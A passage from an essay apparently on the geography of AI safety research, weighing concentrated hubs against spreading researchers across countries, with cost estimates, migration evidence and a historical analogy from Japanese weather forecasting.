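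Researchers who returned to India kept many of their foreign contacts. The share of their co-authors who worked outside India was 32–40 percentage points higher than for researchers who had never left. People who already had good contacts may have been more likely to go abroad, so time abroad may not explain the whole difference.

Siraj and colleagues also mention a study of Indian inventors in which emigration reduced access to knowledge at home on average, although contact with emigrants was especially valuable for India's most-cited inventions. Nearly three-quarters of movers do not return, so India cannot count on returning researchers to make up for its losses. A hub could reduce the harm by paying recruits to supervise students in their home country, which would cost much less than a second post.

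### Should the field concentrate in one or two places?

One argument for concentrating researchers is the shortage of mentors. Five senior researchers in one city can share students and check one another's work. If they are spread across five countries, each may be the only supervisor available, and her students will have nobody to turn to if she leaves. An existing centre can also grow faster than a new one. Australia's institute was still recruiting almost seven months after the government announced it, while companies release new models every few weeks. A company can also more easily trust two or three testing teams with an unreleased model than twenty.

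Spreading researchers across more places makes them less likely to all share the same mistaken assumptions. *There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that too much concentration leads to groupthink, and that the British and Californian communities already have different priorities and improve each other's work through debate. The essay gives no examples, but the argument is plausible for a small field where many people trained in the same few programmes.

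Spreading researchers across countries also protects the field if one government cuts its institute's budget or changes its mission. It offers less protection against losing access to models if the institutes all test models from the same companies. When the White House interrupted the UK institute's access, institutes in other countries could not have made up for the loss on their own, because the companies were American.

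Governments need some national expertise in any case. Australia's planned regulator will have to judge whether a company's model is acceptable there, and it cannot leave that decision to researchers in London. A fairly small team could meet this need if it used other countries' software and test results, so a country can have its own experts without trying to become a world centre for safety research.

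The best way to test whether researchers do better work in large hubs would be to follow those who move between large and small hubs, in both directions. America's H-1B lottery could help, because chance influences which applicants receive a visa. If safety researchers who lost the lottery and joined a small hub did as well as similar researchers who won, concentrating researchers in large hubs would matter less than its supporters think.

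The result would show how many newcomers a small hub must attract to offset any loss. Suppose a hub takes ten established researchers from California. If each becomes 10% less productive, one newcomer of average ability makes up the difference. If each becomes 47% less productive, as the Olympiad ratios would imply in the worst case, the hub needs five. Funders would also have to record who replaced the ten in California and whether researchers elsewhere adopted the hub's methods.

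### Would it be better to fund people where they live?

Suppose £1 million a year pays for five researchers in London at £200,000 each, or 12 in a country with lower salaries at about £83,000 each. The 12 produce more in total if each is at least 42% as productive as a researcher in London (5 ÷ 12). Olympiad medallists who stayed in their home countries produced 36% as much as those who moved to Britain, which would slightly favour London. But part of that gap probably exists because more productive medallists were more likely to leave. If the same researcher would be 50% as productive at home as in London, the 12 would produce as much as six researchers in London.

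Funding people at home can save a smaller share of the total when a project needs a lot of computing, which costs much the same everywhere. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. If a fellow used the full computing allowance, halving the stipend would reduce the combined cost by 14%. The proportional saving is therefore largest for theoretical work, governance research and small experiments.

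Supervision is harder to provide at a distance. Grants such as those of the Alignment Project can reach researchers in many countries, but they mostly suit people who already know how to run a project. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, a proposal by the founder of a hub in Lisbon, would send experienced organisers to new cities for three to six months. Each would set up a hub with a local leader, then advise it from abroad. The founder argues that many people cannot enter the field because they lack the money or passport to move, and reports considerable interest in Lisbon once the hub existed. One commenter replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that existing advisers could help remotely. The founder admits that the most capable local people may leave for London or San Francisco.

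In 1952, in the early years of computer weather forecasting, a Tokyo University student named Kanzaburo Gambo went to Princeton for two years. He then came home and started a monthly seminar with his professor. The group was soon doing original work on typhoons, despite having little money and slow computers. But the national weather agency hired few people, and almost a dozen of the group's graduate students eventually emigrated to American universities. Paying for researchers to spend a year or two with good mentors abroad may be a cheap way to start a safety group at home, but its members will need jobs there to stay.
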